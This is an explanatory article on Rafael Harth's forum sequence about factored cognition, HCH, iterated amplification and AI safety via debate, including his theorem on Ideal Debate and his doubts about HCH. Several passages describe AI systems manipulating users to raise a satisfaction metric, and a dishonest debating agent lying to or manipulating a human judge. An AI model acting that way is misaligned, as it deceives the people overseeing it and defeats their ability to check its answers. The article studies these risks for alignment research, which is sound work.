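# Rafael Harth's Factored Cognition Sequence on HCH, Iterated Amplification and Debate

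## What is factored cognition, and what did Harth want to know about it?

Factored cognition is a way of solving hard problems by splitting them into smaller, mostly independent ones, and splitting those again, until one person can handle each piece in a short time. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Factored cognition matters to AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, because iterated amplification and debate depend on it. Both are proposals for training very capable systems. Between November 2020 and January 2021 Rafael Harth, who had just finished a master's degree and worked on his own, published eight posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He wanted to know whether problems can be split as far as the two proposals require.

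Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of its project, opens with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes and a computer. The person can answer many questions in that time, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because learning the field takes longer. The person then gets a hundred assistants, each a copy of that person with its own fifteen minutes, who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Every assistant also gets a hundred assistants, and so on. Ought wanted to find out which questions such an arrangement could and could not answer.

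### Training a system that knows more than its teacher

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, such as a label, a score or an example to copy. In the board game Go, the signal is easy to obtain however well the system plays, because anyone can count the score to see who won. But an economic policy decision may take years to show its effects, so someone has to estimate its quality in advance, and that estimate stops being useful once the system understands the economy better than the person judging it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers often use something they can measure instead, such as user satisfaction, but a system under strong pressure to raise that number may learn to manipulate its users.

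Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, framed this as a problem of outer alignment, or making the training signal reward what the designers want. Inner alignment is the separate problem of whether a trained system that pursues its own goals pursues the ones the signal rewards. A language model that learns to predict the next word gets no reward for being useful or friendly. A question-answering system that learns from human approval is rewarded for answers people like, whether or not they are true. Harth thought the difficulty would remain even if AI progress were gradual, people could switch the systems off, and human-level AI were fifty years away. His main evidence was how long it had taken anyone to write down a training scheme that did not clearly fail at outer alignment. This is only an argument from past failure, but it explains why he thought two candidate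 schemes were worth months of work.

### Amplification and its limit

Harth explains Paul Christiano's iterated amplification proposal through a character named Hannah, a smart human who can answer questions up to some level of difficulty.

First, her trainers distil her, which means they train a model to imitate her answers. The model is slightly worse than Hannah, but it answers in milliseconds what would take her hours. The next step is amplification, in which Hannah gets access to the model. She gives it the easier subquestions and spends her own time on the rest, so the pair should do better than Hannah alone. Then the trainers distil the pair into a new model, hand that model to Hannah, and repeat. The model she consults improves with each round, though Hannah stays the same. The scheme works only if amplification adds more competence than distillation loses, and if distilling an honest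 agent produces an honest model.

Christiano and colleagues ran this loop on five toy tasks. In one, the system had to say where an element ends up after a permutation acts on it *k* times. When *k* is even, this can be split into finding where the element lands after half the steps and then asking the same question again from there. The system learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues said the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which is the question Harth's sequence is about.

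If the imitation were perfect, the model Hannah consults would behave like Hannah consulting an earlier model, which would behave like Hannah consulting a still earlier one. Written out in full, this is a tree of Hannahs, and its infinite version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in 2016) defines it using a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

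One reader asked how this process could end, since if Hugh only forwards his question, each copy of him will do the same. Another replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the rest into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he asks his copies to prove three lemmas that would settle it. The copy with the first lemma asks for proofs of smaller lemmas, and eventually a copy receives one it can prove directly and returns the proof to the copy that asked.

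In a later comment on the same page, Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and thinking time per copy, not counting time spent waiting for answers. He was unsure whether any human with an hour per copy would make the whole tree superintelligent. The schemes also differ in memory. In weak HCH, the version Harth mostly studied, every subquestion goes to a fresh copy. In strong HCH, a human can return to the same copy and refer other copies to it.

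HCH is a target that real training can only approach. For example, the HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play, but no trained model could play that well.

Everything depends on the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. Informally, the hypothesis is that every question in some class can be broken into easier questions whose answers settle it, and that these can be broken down further until a smart human can answer each piece in about fifteen minutes. Each round of training also requires this kind of decomposition. If the current model can answer super hard questions and the next one should answer super-duper hard ones, Hannah has to break a super-duper hard question into pieces that are at most super hard. Progress may stall at any level where she can't do this.

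Christiano and colleagues were hopeful, partly because the split need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from. They also noted that human organisations often outperform individuals. Neither point guarantees that the gains continue at every level, and Hannah might not be clever enough to find a good split even if one exists. Harth saw that last possibility as a motivation for debate.

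### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. For example, the judge might ask two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent expects to change the judge's mind. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

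Harth gives the judge two rules. An agent challenged on a particular part of its argument must defend that part, and loses if it changes the subject. Whichever agent is right on the last, narrowest point wins the entire debate. The second rule makes sense because the challenger can attack any part of the argument, so a failed challenge suggests that no other part was weaker. As Harth acknowledged, the argument could still be wrong elsewhere if the challenger wasn't strong enough to find the flaw.

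One tree of questions is enough to compare the two schemes. Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the primes below a large number, say 1,024. This splits into counting the primes below 512 and counting the rest. Each half splits again, and ten levels down every question is whether a single number is prime, which a person can check.

Amplification works on a small part of this tree at a time. If the current model reliably counts the primes in any range of 64 numbers, Hannah can count the primes below 128 by asking the model for the count in each half and adding the results. There are 18 primes below 64 and 13 from 64 to 127, so the total is 31. The next model learns from such sums to handle ranges of 128 numbers, and later rounds move further up the tree.

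Debate follows a single path from top to bottom. There are 172 primes below 1,024. An agent who says there are 173 has to state how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, so the opponent points to it, and the first agent must then split that half in turn. After ten challenges, the two disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge does some addition along the way and checks that number, without having to check the other 1,023.

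The path is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size, and informative because the opponent steers it towards the weakest point. In debate, the human also doesn't have to work out how to split the question, which can matter a lot when it has many branches. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate two statements long finds the best one, because the opponent can beat any inferior answer by suggesting a better one. An amplification tree has to make comparisons through the whole list, so it grows deeper as the list grows longer. However, every debate needs a verdict, so in practice developers would have to train another model to imitate the judge, and the verdicts must be accurate at every level of skill the debaters pass through.

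### What the splitting is for

Harth thought the purpose of decomposition was outer alignment rather than making AI systems smarter, and that a designer who cared only about capability could use a simpler scheme, closer to how the Go program AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. Christiano and colleagues granted that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

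The procedure is inefficient, but its benefit is that a human makes a judgment at every step. If the current model answers honestly and Hannah combines its answers correctly, the pair is honest. If distillation preserves honesty, the next model is honest too, and the same argument applies to each round. Debate has the same structure. If everything after the first agent's opening answer were removed, it would be an ordinary question-answering system with a judge who may be unable to tell whether the answer is true.

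Harth drew the distinction a little too sharply. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training signal for hard tasks partly for safety and partly because no system could learn those tasks without one.

### Hiding complexity

Hannah's model has no memory and gives short answers, so she has to give it subproblems and can't ask it to make gradual progress on a whole problem. In *Hiding Complexity*, the second post, Harth tried to define a subproblem, which is difficult because any hour of useful thought could count as the solution to something.

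His criterion is the length of the part of a subproblem's solution that is needed to solve the whole problem. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour comes away with ideas about many moves, too many to convey in a brief message. Working out how good it would be to move the bishop to the square e5 may also take a lot of thought, but if the move loses, everything needed for the larger problem fits into three words: "Be5 is terrible."

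A program of 900,000 lines is far more than three times as hard to write as one of 300,000, because each line has to fit with more of the others. If the program divides cleanly into three parts, three teams can write one part each and treat the other two as interfaces, which are short specifications of what a part takes in and gives back. Each team's job is then only slightly harder than writing a stand-alone program of 300,000 lines. Harth measured the quality of a split by how much complexity it hides in this way, and he came to see much of human learning as the same process.

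A commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose *f* is a function that produces long strings, and the problem is to compute XOR(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)), which compares the two strings bit by bit and marks where they differ. The natural decomposition is to compute *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) separately, then combine them. This seems like a good decomposition even though both intermediate results are long. The commenter preferred to rate a decomposition by the total work needed to solve the problem that way.

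Harth took this seriously because the rest of the sequence relied on the idea, and he acknowledged that the post might not be quite right. He replied that the final answer is as long as the intermediate ones, so the example is weaker than it looks. By his criterion, the best way to split the problem in two would be to compute the first half of the final string and then the second half, each with a solution half as long. He said that whether those halves are easier to compute depends on *f*.

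That concession matters because, for some functions, getting half of the output takes as much work as getting all of it. For these functions, Harth's preferred split would run *f* four times and the natural one would run it twice, so the commenter's measure and Harth's would rank the two splits in opposite orders. Short solutions are a good sign in a decomposition, but they aren't enough to judge it by.

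Another reader doubted the software analogy, because no company knows in advance how many lines each part of a project will take. Harth defended the comparison but agreed, elsewhere in the discussion, that people often can't see how to divide a topic until they have thought about it a great deal. After finishing the sequence, he added a note that the criterion assumes a bird's-eye view of the problem, so it suits an honest debater, who already understands the answer, better than a human who starts out not understanding the question. This difference led him to separate verdicts on debate and HCH.

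### The plan of the sequence

In the *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) explained why one newcomer should write about a subject that Ought, with at least five people, had studied for several years. Ought's work was mostly empirical. Ought (2020), for example, reported experiments in which participants judged arguments one step at a time. Harth used mathematics and what he called epistemic rationality, in practice close attention to how people think, rather than experiments. He believed that almost nothing he wrote overlapped with Ought's published work.

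The index page, *Factored Cognition*, lists the guide and *Hiding Complexity* first, as prologues, followed by the preface. Two mathematical posts come next, with a formal model and a theorem about debate. A short post then covers common misunderstandings, including the one about capability. The last two are about whether the human's task in both schemes stays manageable as the problems get harder. Harth had planned a separate post for his conclusions, but he put them in the eighth, along with his doubts about HCH.

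## When can debate lead a human judge to the right answer?

Harth answered this question for an idealised form of debate, which he defined in the two mathematical posts that follow the *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*. Roughly, the judge reaches the right answer when the first agent can explain it in terms of simpler statements, and keep explaining those in turn until only statements the judge can verify remain.

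### Explanations and the rules of Ideal Debate

An explanation of a statement is a list of statements that together imply it. The last item on the list is always the claim that the others do imply it, which Harth calls the implication statement. In the earlier example of counting primes, an explanation of "there are 172 primes below 1,024" has three items:

- There are 97 primes below 512.
- There are 75 primes from 512 to 1,023.
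- Those two counts imply that there are 172 primes below 1,024.

Because the list includes the implication, anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute one of the statements on the list. Harth doesn't give the second agent a special move for objecting that a conclusion doesn't follow, because he sees no sharp line between implications and facts. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many primes seems like a plain fact, but it also follows from the axioms of set theory. He therefore treats both implications and facts as statements that an agent can challenge and explain.

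In Ideal Debate, the first agent answers a question and explains its answer. The second agent points to one item in the explanation, and the first agent either explains that item or ends the debate. If the debate ends, a human judge tries to verify the item. The first agent wins if the judge succeeds, and the second agent wins otherwise. Being unsure counts as failure, and Harth later clarified that even 80% confidence isn't enough. The first agent must end the debate after finitely many steps, or it could avoid judgment forever by adding explanations.

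Harth assumed that both agents are maximally powerful, so the first can search every explanation that exists and the second always finds the part that will give the judge the most trouble. He also initially assumed that the first agent is honest. He left out ambiguous words, attempts to manipulate the judge, debaters that are still weak early in training, and agents with aims beyond winning the current debate.

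### Cognition spaces, paths and debate trees

To say when the first agent wins, Harth uses a cognition space to measure how hard the judge's job is. A cognition space is a pair (*S*, *d*), where *S* is the set of everything a particular human would consider a statement, and *d* gives each statement a positive number for how hard that human would find it to verify, so different judges have different cognition spaces. Verifying a statement can be harder than understanding it. For example, most people can understand the claim that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside the set, but verifying it is much harder.

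The scale is arbitrary, so Harth set the hardest statement the judge can verify at 1.

A debate follows a path through the space, from the answer to an explanation of it, then to an explanation of one item in that explanation, and so on to a final statement. The judge has to verify only the final statement, so the path is as difficult as that statement.

A debate tree is the first agent's plan for every challenge the second agent might make. It starts from a single statement, the answer, and each branch leads from a statement to the explanation the first agent would give for it. Each statement has at most one explanation, and if it has none, the first agent would end the debate there. Harth thought textbooks should present proofs in roughly this form, so that readers could expand the steps they doubted, although a textbook would avoid repetition, which doesn't matter in a debate tree.

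Harth's definition of a path needs a small correction. It lets a path stop at any statement, including one with a further explanation in the tree. Every tree would then contain a path that stops at the answer itself, so no explanation could make a hard answer easier. Paths have to continue until they reach a statement with no further explanation in the tree, as they do in Harth's proof.

With that settled, the outcome is easy to work out. Given a tree, the second agent picks the path with the hardest final statement. The first agent expects this, so it picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. Debate can handle the question if

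min over trees (max over paths *d*(path)) ≤ 1,

where the trees are all those that start from the correct answer. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis for Ideal Debate is the claim that this holds for every question in a given set. Harth assumed for simplicity that each question has exactly one correct answer.

### A small case

Suppose the correct answer has difficulty 5, so the judge can't verify it directly, and there are two ways to explain it. Explanation A has two ordinary statements, with difficulties 0.6 and 0.8, and an implication with difficulty 0.9. Explanation B has items with difficulties 0.2, 3 and 0.4. For now, suppose nobody can explain any of these items further.

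| First agent's plan | Statements the judge might have to verify | Hardest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Give explanation A | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Give explanation B | 0.2, 3, 0.4 | 3 |

The first agent chooses A, the second challenges the implication, and the judge verifies it. The value of the game is 0.9, so debate can handle the question. Choosing B would be worse, even though it contains the two easiest statements in the table, because the second agent would challenge the item with difficulty 3. A's difficulties add up to 2.3, but the total doesn't matter because the judge only has to verify one item.

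If A's implication instead has difficulty 1.4 and the first agent stops there, the judge fails, and B is still worse. But if the first agent can explain the implication with statements of difficulty 0.7 and 0.5 and a new implication of difficulty 0.6, the judge might have to verify a statement of difficulty 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.6. The hardest of these is 0.8, so debate can handle the question again, and the final statement is easier than in the original case.

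Every explanation adds a new implication, so the process can end only if the judge can see directly that some conclusions follow. For the same reason, one enormous explanation is rarely useful. An agent could explain the count of 172 primes by listing whether each number below 1,024 is prime, and each entry would be fairly easy to check. But the second agent would then challenge the implication that more than a thousand entries add up to 172. Repeatedly splitting the range in half replaces this large sum with many small ones.

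### The theorem

Harth's theorem describes the same questions from the bottom up. Layer 0 contains all the statements the judge can verify directly, those with difficulty at most 1. Layer 1 adds to these every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of layer 0 statements. Layer 2 adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of layer 1 statements, and so on. In the original toy case, the answer is in layer 1. When A's implication has difficulty 1.4, the implication is in layer 1 and the answer is in layer 2.

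The theorem is that Ideal Debate can handle a question if and only if its correct answer appears in one of these layers.

Harth proved a slightly stronger result by induction. For every whole number *k*, the statements in layer *k* are exactly the ones that some debate tree of depth at most *k* can handle, where depth is the largest number of explanations along any path. When *k* is 0, the tree contains no explanations, so the judge has to verify the statement itself. The tree can handle the statement exactly when its difficulty is at most 1, which is the definition of layer 0.

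Suppose the result holds for *k*. Any statement in layer *k* + 1 that isn't already in layer *k* has an explanation whose items are all in layer *k*, so each item has a working tree of depth at most *k*. The first agent can combine these trees under the explanation. Whichever item the second agent challenges, the debate continues in a working tree, so the combined tree also works, and its depth is at most *k* + 1. Conversely, removing the first step of a working tree of depth at most *k* + 1 leaves a working tree of depth at most *k* for each item in the first explanation. Those items are therefore in layer *k*, so the original statement is in layer *k* + 1.

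Most of this follows directly from the definitions. A debate tree describes repeated explanation starting from the answer, and the layers describe it starting from the judge. The proof shows that the two descriptions match. Harth thought the first half of the sequence probably contained no great surprises, but he found it encouraging that the outcome of a contest between two powerful agents can be described without mentioning either agent. Writing down the definitions also helped him, because his first formal model was different and he came to think it was wrong.

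Harth tried to formalise HCH further but gave up, because a model that leaves out how its humans split questions leaves out most of what matters. Instead, he defined HCH's version of the hypothesis as the claim that HCH can solve every question in the set. The humans in HCH might miss an easy explanation that a perfect debater would find, so he rejected the idea that both schemes depend on a single Factored Cognition Hypothesis.

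### A worked proof

Harth's best illustration is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Let *T* be a linear operator on seven-dimensional real space, which means a rule that transforms each vector by multiplying it by a fixed 7×7 matrix. *T*² means applying *T* twice, and *I* leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. The exercise is to prove that *T*² + *T* + *I* is never nilpotent.

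The proof relies on an eigenvector, a non-zero vector *v* that *T* merely multiplies by some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Every operator on a real space of odd dimension has one. Harth first split the proof into seven claims:

1. *T* has a real eigenvalue λ with a non-zero eigenvector *v*.
2. (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = (λ² + λ + 1)*v*.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. If α stands for (λ + ½)² + ¾, then α > 0.
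5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v* ≠ 0.
6. Claim 5 implies that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)ᵏ*v* = αᵏ*v* ≠ 0 for every positive whole number *k*.
7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that *T*² + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent.

(Harth wrote "> 0" in claims 5 and 6, but α*v* is a vector, and the proof only needs it not to be zero.)

A judge who couldn't follow the whole proof could still verify much of it. Claim 3 is high-school algebra and can be checked without knowing what an eigenvector is. Claims 4 and 6 are almost as easy, and claim 5 requires some comfort with equations. The judge can check claim 1 by looking up the theorem, without understanding why it is true. Only claims 2 and 7 require someone to explain concepts from linear algebra.

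Harth then gave a second version, which he considered better:

1. *T* has a real eigenvalue with a non-zero eigenvector *v*, as before.
2. There is a positive number α such that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v*.
3. Claims 1 and 2 imply that *T*² + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent.

If the second agent challenges the new claim 2, the first agent defends it with the old claims 2 to 5. If the second agent challenges the new claim 3, the first agent uses the old claim 6. The advantage is that the top level contains only the facts about α that the rest of the argument uses, namely that α is positive and that the operator multiplies *v* by it. A judge can check either how to construct α or why it solves the exercise without having to understand the other. Harth describes this way of hiding complexity in his earlier post.

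By his formal measure, though, the second version might be no better than the first. The judge may have to assess the old claim 2 in either version, and if a particular judge finds that statement the hardest, both trees are equally difficult. The second version scores better only if it makes the hardest final statement easier, for example by replacing the long implication in the old claim 7.

### How much the judge must know

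One reader objected that the judge can't look at the last statement alone. In Harth's example of a debate about primes, that statement contained symbols such as *y*, *a* and *b*, and *y* was defined two levels further up. Harth agreed that his presentation had been misleading and clarified that a statement is the full claim, including whatever its words refer to, not just the string of text. The same string can therefore express different statements in different debates. A statement can also depend on a term that the first agent hasn't defined yet, as long as cross-examination (questioning an agent about what it meant) keeps that agent's use of the term consistent.

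He accepted that later statements in a debate would tend to be harder because they depend on more earlier concepts, but he denied that the judge would have to understand everything. Suppose the first agent asserts that a function with two particular properties exists, and the second agent challenges something else. The judge can then take the function's existence for granted, and the debate never includes the pages about how to construct it.

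This reply saves the theorem but makes it harder to tell when the theorem applies. The difficulty of a statement must now include the work of picking up its context, so a small piece of an argument isn't necessarily easy. The exercise has a minor example. Claim 5 cites only claims 2 to 4, but α*v* is non-zero partly because *v* is, which comes from claim 1. The judge also needs some background. Harth noted that his example about primes required mathematical notation and logical thinking, so not everyone could judge it. He cared about how fast the difficulty grows as the questions get harder.

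Another reader thought the judge would have to be completely certain of the final statement, and doubted this could work outside formal mathematics. For example, suppose an answer depends on ten independent statements, each 95% likely to be true, and the judge accepts any statement that is at least 95% likely. The chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If one is false, a perfect second agent will point to it, but the judge will accept it anyway.

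Harth's rule that 80% confidence isn't enough helps prevent this, but with so strict a judge, an honest agent loses whenever the best available evidence leaves real doubt, as it often does in history, medicine or economic policy. The reader suggested letting both agents make arguments and, if the judge accepted both, giving the win to the agent with the shorter one. This would favour simple arguments, which aren't always right.

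Mathematics is the most promising case because formal proof systems break every proof into steps of a few basic kinds. Outside mathematics, the theorem doesn't establish which real questions meet its conditions. That depends on which explanations exist and how hard particular people find each statement, which Harth didn't measure.

### When the first agent lies

The theorem identifies the questions on which an honest first agent can win, but a dishonest one might be able to win on them too. Harth regarded his hypothesis as necessary for debate to work, but perhaps not sufficient.

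To study lies, Harth added false statements to the model and assumed that any explanation of a false statement contains at least one false item. This already follows from his definition of an explanation, because if every item were true, including the implication, the original statement would be true too. A perfect second agent can therefore point to a false item at every step, so the final statement will be false wherever the first agent chooses to stop.

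For example, the exercise's claim would be false on a two-dimensional plane. If *T* rotates every vector by 120 degrees, then *T*² rotates it by 240 degrees, and the original vector and its two rotated copies add up to zero. So *T*² + *T* + *I* sends every vector to zero, which makes it nilpotent. Suppose the first agent still says that *T*² + *T* + *I* is never nilpotent on the plane, and offers the same seven claims. The second agent should challenge claim 1, because this rotation has no real eigenvector. A judge who looks up the theorem will find that it covers only odd dimensions.

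If the judge never accepts a false statement, no lie can win. But the difficulty numbers measure how hard it is to verify that a statement is true and don't account for how easily someone could persuade the judge of a false one. Harth had conflicting intuitions about how easy that would be. The liar would need a final statement that looks simple and obviously true but is false, which sounds extremely hard to find. But the liar may be a superintelligent system trying to outwit a human.

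The result also depends on both agents debating perfectly. A weaker first agent may miss the best explanation, so debate can handle fewer questions. If the second agent is weaker, it may miss the hardest part of the explanation, which lets more true answers win but also more false ones. Harth didn't know whether the two effects would cancel out. In practice, a model would debate itself, so he expected the two agents to be equally competent. But the second agent could still miss some lies, which debate researchers had already found to be a serious practical problem.

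Harth was more worried that the first agent would ignore the argument and manipulate the judge. Ideal Debate makes this danger worse because the first agent writes all the text and decides when the debate ends, while the second can only point and so can't warn the judge. Ordinary debate lets both agents speak freely, so the second can expose a trick, but it has no comparable theorem about who wins. Harth strongly suspected that running Ideal Debate literally would be "a recipe for disaster". He wanted the judge at least to be able to declare a winner early, and he thought the second agent would probably also need a way to report manipulation. If those risks were under control, he would still have kept the real game as close to Ideal Debate as possible.

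## Why did Harth doubt that HCH could become superintelligent?

Harth doubted that HCH could become superintelligent mainly because the humans in HCH have to find a good way to split each problem, while the judge in Ideal Debate only has to check part of a split that someone else has found. He compared the honest first agent in a debate to a professor choosing the cleanest way to demonstrate a result, and the human in HCH to a student who doesn't know the answer yet.

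For some questions this makes no difference. People would break up 987 × 123 in much the same way whether or not they knew the product. It does make a difference for proving that there are infinitely many primes. A debater who knows the proof can start from the claim that one can construct a new prime from any finite set of primes, but many people who had never seen the proof wouldn't think to ask whether that was possible.

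### Searching for an explanation

Harth thought Ideal Debate could almost be described as HCH in which every human can consult a decomposition oracle, an imagined source that always supplies the best way to split a problem. When an HCH tree proves a theorem, its questions and answers form a debate tree, but a much larger and less elegant one than a perfect debater would choose. Without the oracle, everyone in the tree can also miss an easy explanation.

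In an exercise Harth set his readers, a human in HCH can look at 100 explanations of the correct answer, picked at random from all that exist. She succeeds if the difficulties of the items in one of them add up to at most 100. (The total matters here, unlike in debate, because she needs the whole explanation to reach the answer.) In Harth's solution, each explanation consists of one statement and the claim that it implies the answer. One explanation has two items of difficulty 1, and all the others are impossibly hard. A perfect debater would always use the easy explanation, but the human finds it 1% of the time if there are 10,000 explanations and 0.01% of the time if there are a million.

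The numbers are arbitrary, so the exercise shows only that the two schemes can give different results. It also leaves out the human's helpers. If she gave each of a hundred copies a different hundred explanations, they would cover all 10,000 and one copy would find the easy one. A reader made the general point that HCH could do without the oracle by searching every possible decomposition. Harth agreed that literal HCH could, but he excluded this brute-force search because no trained model could emulate it. His argument is therefore about humans who have to think of good questions, and he next considered how people do that.

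### Cognitive primitives

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, had described on a podcast an intuition against factored cognition based on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. An earlier forum post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, tells the full story. Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. He replied with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved all such problems. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

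Checking a solution takes only arithmetic. For example, on a street of 288 houses, the house numbers on each side of 204 add up to 20,706. The post accepted that explicit verbal reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but doubted that it could generate them.

Harth didn't think Ramanujan's flashes were a special kind of thought. When people catch a ball, their brains work out roughly where it will land, but they have no access to the calculation. The answer to 5 × 8 also just appears. Harth thought people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards, however they reached it. For example, someone might feel sure that a conjecture is true and then find a short proof two minutes later. After that they would cite the proof, even though it can't be what convinced them.

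Harth thought this strengthened the objection, because all thinking then depends on steps that nobody can inspect or split. He called these steps cognitive primitives, adapting another forum member's phrase. A primitive is a mental operation that a person performs in one step without seeing how it is done. Many programmers know immediately that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while other people have to keep doubling from 2, and may need several steps just to double 512. Ramanujan used a primitive to do something most people couldn't do in a month.

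Primitives also decompose problems. Someone who can't multiply 12 by 17 in one step will probably think of an easier problem, 10 × 17, and then add 2 × 17 to get 170 + 34 = 204. The brain has no separate module for splitting problems this way, so some primitive must take one problem as input and output another. Harth saw the same process in everyday decisions, such as choosing a Christmas present for a friend. A person might first ask what the friend's hobbies are, and only later ask what kind of present the friend couldn't choose better herself.

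People acquire primitives through talent and long experience with many examples. Harth mentioned the popular claim that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours. He doubted that the figure was literally true, but a copy who exists for an hour can't get close to it. She can learn a little in that time, and the designers could choose an expert who already has a good set of primitives, but the tree can't expand that set much.

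The judge in a debate has the same limitation. Harth thought this mattered less in debate because formal proof systems suggest that a limited set of skills is enough to follow an argument. He saw no similar reason to think that limited skills are enough to find an argument.

Christiano was more hopeful. A reader of his post on HCH asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each human had one day and could ask the next level ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and work out general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers to other copies, though he said most people weren't so optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies and do about three million years of thinking in total. But the reader replied that one day isn't enough for a copy to become fluent in calculus. The reader also asked what the people at each level would do all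 day, and nobody in the discussion answered.

### An hour with helpers or a century alone

Harth compared two thinkers to find out what HCH lacks. H, the human at the top of an HCH tree, has one hour and gets immediate answers from her helpers. D thinks alone for a hundred years. Harth was addressing readers who believed that D would be superintelligent but were less sure about H.

H and D both use factored cognition, since D also breaks problems into subproblems. Both can also choose each question based on everything they have learned so far. One difference, which Harth called the alternating problem, is that D can switch between asking questions and working on them millions of times, while H can do so only as often as an hour allows. However, H gets a full answer to each question her helpers can handle, while D may make only slight progress on each of hers.

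The outcome depends on how much each answer helps H. Harth assigned each problem a number for its difficulty and supposed that H solves the problem once her progress reaches that number. If each answer gave her a fixed fraction of the progress she needed, say a tenth, ten questions would be enough for a problem of any difficulty.

He rejected this with three examples. The first is to write 1/(*a* + *bi*) in the form *c* + *di*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Asking how to make the denominator real almost solves it. The second is the exercise about *T*² + *T* + *I* from the previous section, where learning what "nilpotent" means is only a small step. The third is to decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem when he wrote, where a typical question gets a person almost nowhere. (Harth called this the twin prime conjecture, but it is Goldbach's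 conjecture.)

He proposed instead that an answer increases H's progress by a fraction *c* of what she already has, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. A chess player might study several lines before noticing that the opponent's light-squared bishop can trap her queen in most of them. Only then does she know to ask how to deal with the bishop. If progress starts at 1, then after *t* questions it is

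progress = (1 + *c*)ᵗ.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and H asks one question a minute. Harth supposed that D might get a thousandth as much from each question, because she may spend only a few seconds on it.

| Thinker | Questions | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | 60 | 304 |
| D | 60 | 1.006 |
| D | 10,000 | 2.7 |
| D | 57,200 | 305 |
| D | 100,000 | 22,000 |

D overtakes H after about 57,200 questions. At five seconds each, that takes about 80 hours, which leaves D almost the entire century. H can't solve a problem of difficulty 1,000 even if every helper answers perfectly. Harth thought HCH would fail in the same way. Up to some level of difficulty, each human gets perfect answers to her subquestions and can answer perfectly herself. At the next level, an hour is too short to build up the understanding she needs, so the tree can't solve harder problems.

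Harth admitted that real progress comes in jumps and that the formula is an approximation. The exact form of growth doesn't much affect the comparison. If each answer added a fixed amount instead, D would still overtake H, after 60,000 questions. The important assumption is that the helpers can't raise H's limit, however capable they are, because the quality of her questions holds her back. Harth supported this assumption with made-up examples and his own experience of thinking, rather than measurements.

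The assumption is false for some problems. H can count the primes in a range by asking two questions, one about each half, however large the range is. This follows the fixed-fraction rule that Harth rejected. A participant in another forum discussion gave the example of choosing a house. One copy could check safety in one neighbourhood, another could check prices there, and others could compare the results, without anyone needing a long chain of thought. Harth's model fits research better, because researchers often don't know what to ask until they have answered another question.

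Losing to D also wouldn't prove that HCH is weak. Another participant in that discussion said that the argument for safety requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert, and that the comparison with one person thinking for a long time was mostly an aid to intuition.

The limit on alternation is also less strict than it looks. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a chain in which each short-lived human leaves notes for a successor, allowing a very large number of steps of "thinking, sketching, and revising". HCH can do this too. H can work for most of her hour, give the question and her notes to a fresh copy of herself, and return the copy's answer. The copy can do the same. The chain can alternate as often as D does, provided each human can read and write the notes in the time available. Whether it would think as well as D depends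 on how much of a person's understanding fits into those notes.

### What gets lost in writing

Harth called this second difference between H and D the translation problem. A person thinking alone keeps what she has learned, but copies in a tree have to translate what they learn into text and back. If H's helpers work for 1,000 hours in total, she gets what they wrote, but not the understanding she would have gained by thinking for 1,000 hours herself. They also can't give her their new skills, because she would need to practise.

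Writing also loses context in both directions. Suppose H asks a helper a question, and the helper asks a second helper another question to answer it. The second question might matter more to the whole problem than the first, but H sees only the answer to the one she asked. Harth believed something like this had nearly happened in his own work, where the idea of Ideal Debate started as a footnote.

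H could try to solve this by asking her helpers what to ask next, but Harth raised two objections. First, if good questions come from the answers to earlier ones, the helpers can't find the best question without working on the problem itself, and finding the perfect questions may be about as hard as solving it. Second, H would need this advice repeatedly, and each time after the first she would have to explain everything she had worked out since. That would take up her hour and go against the idea of splitting work into independent tasks.

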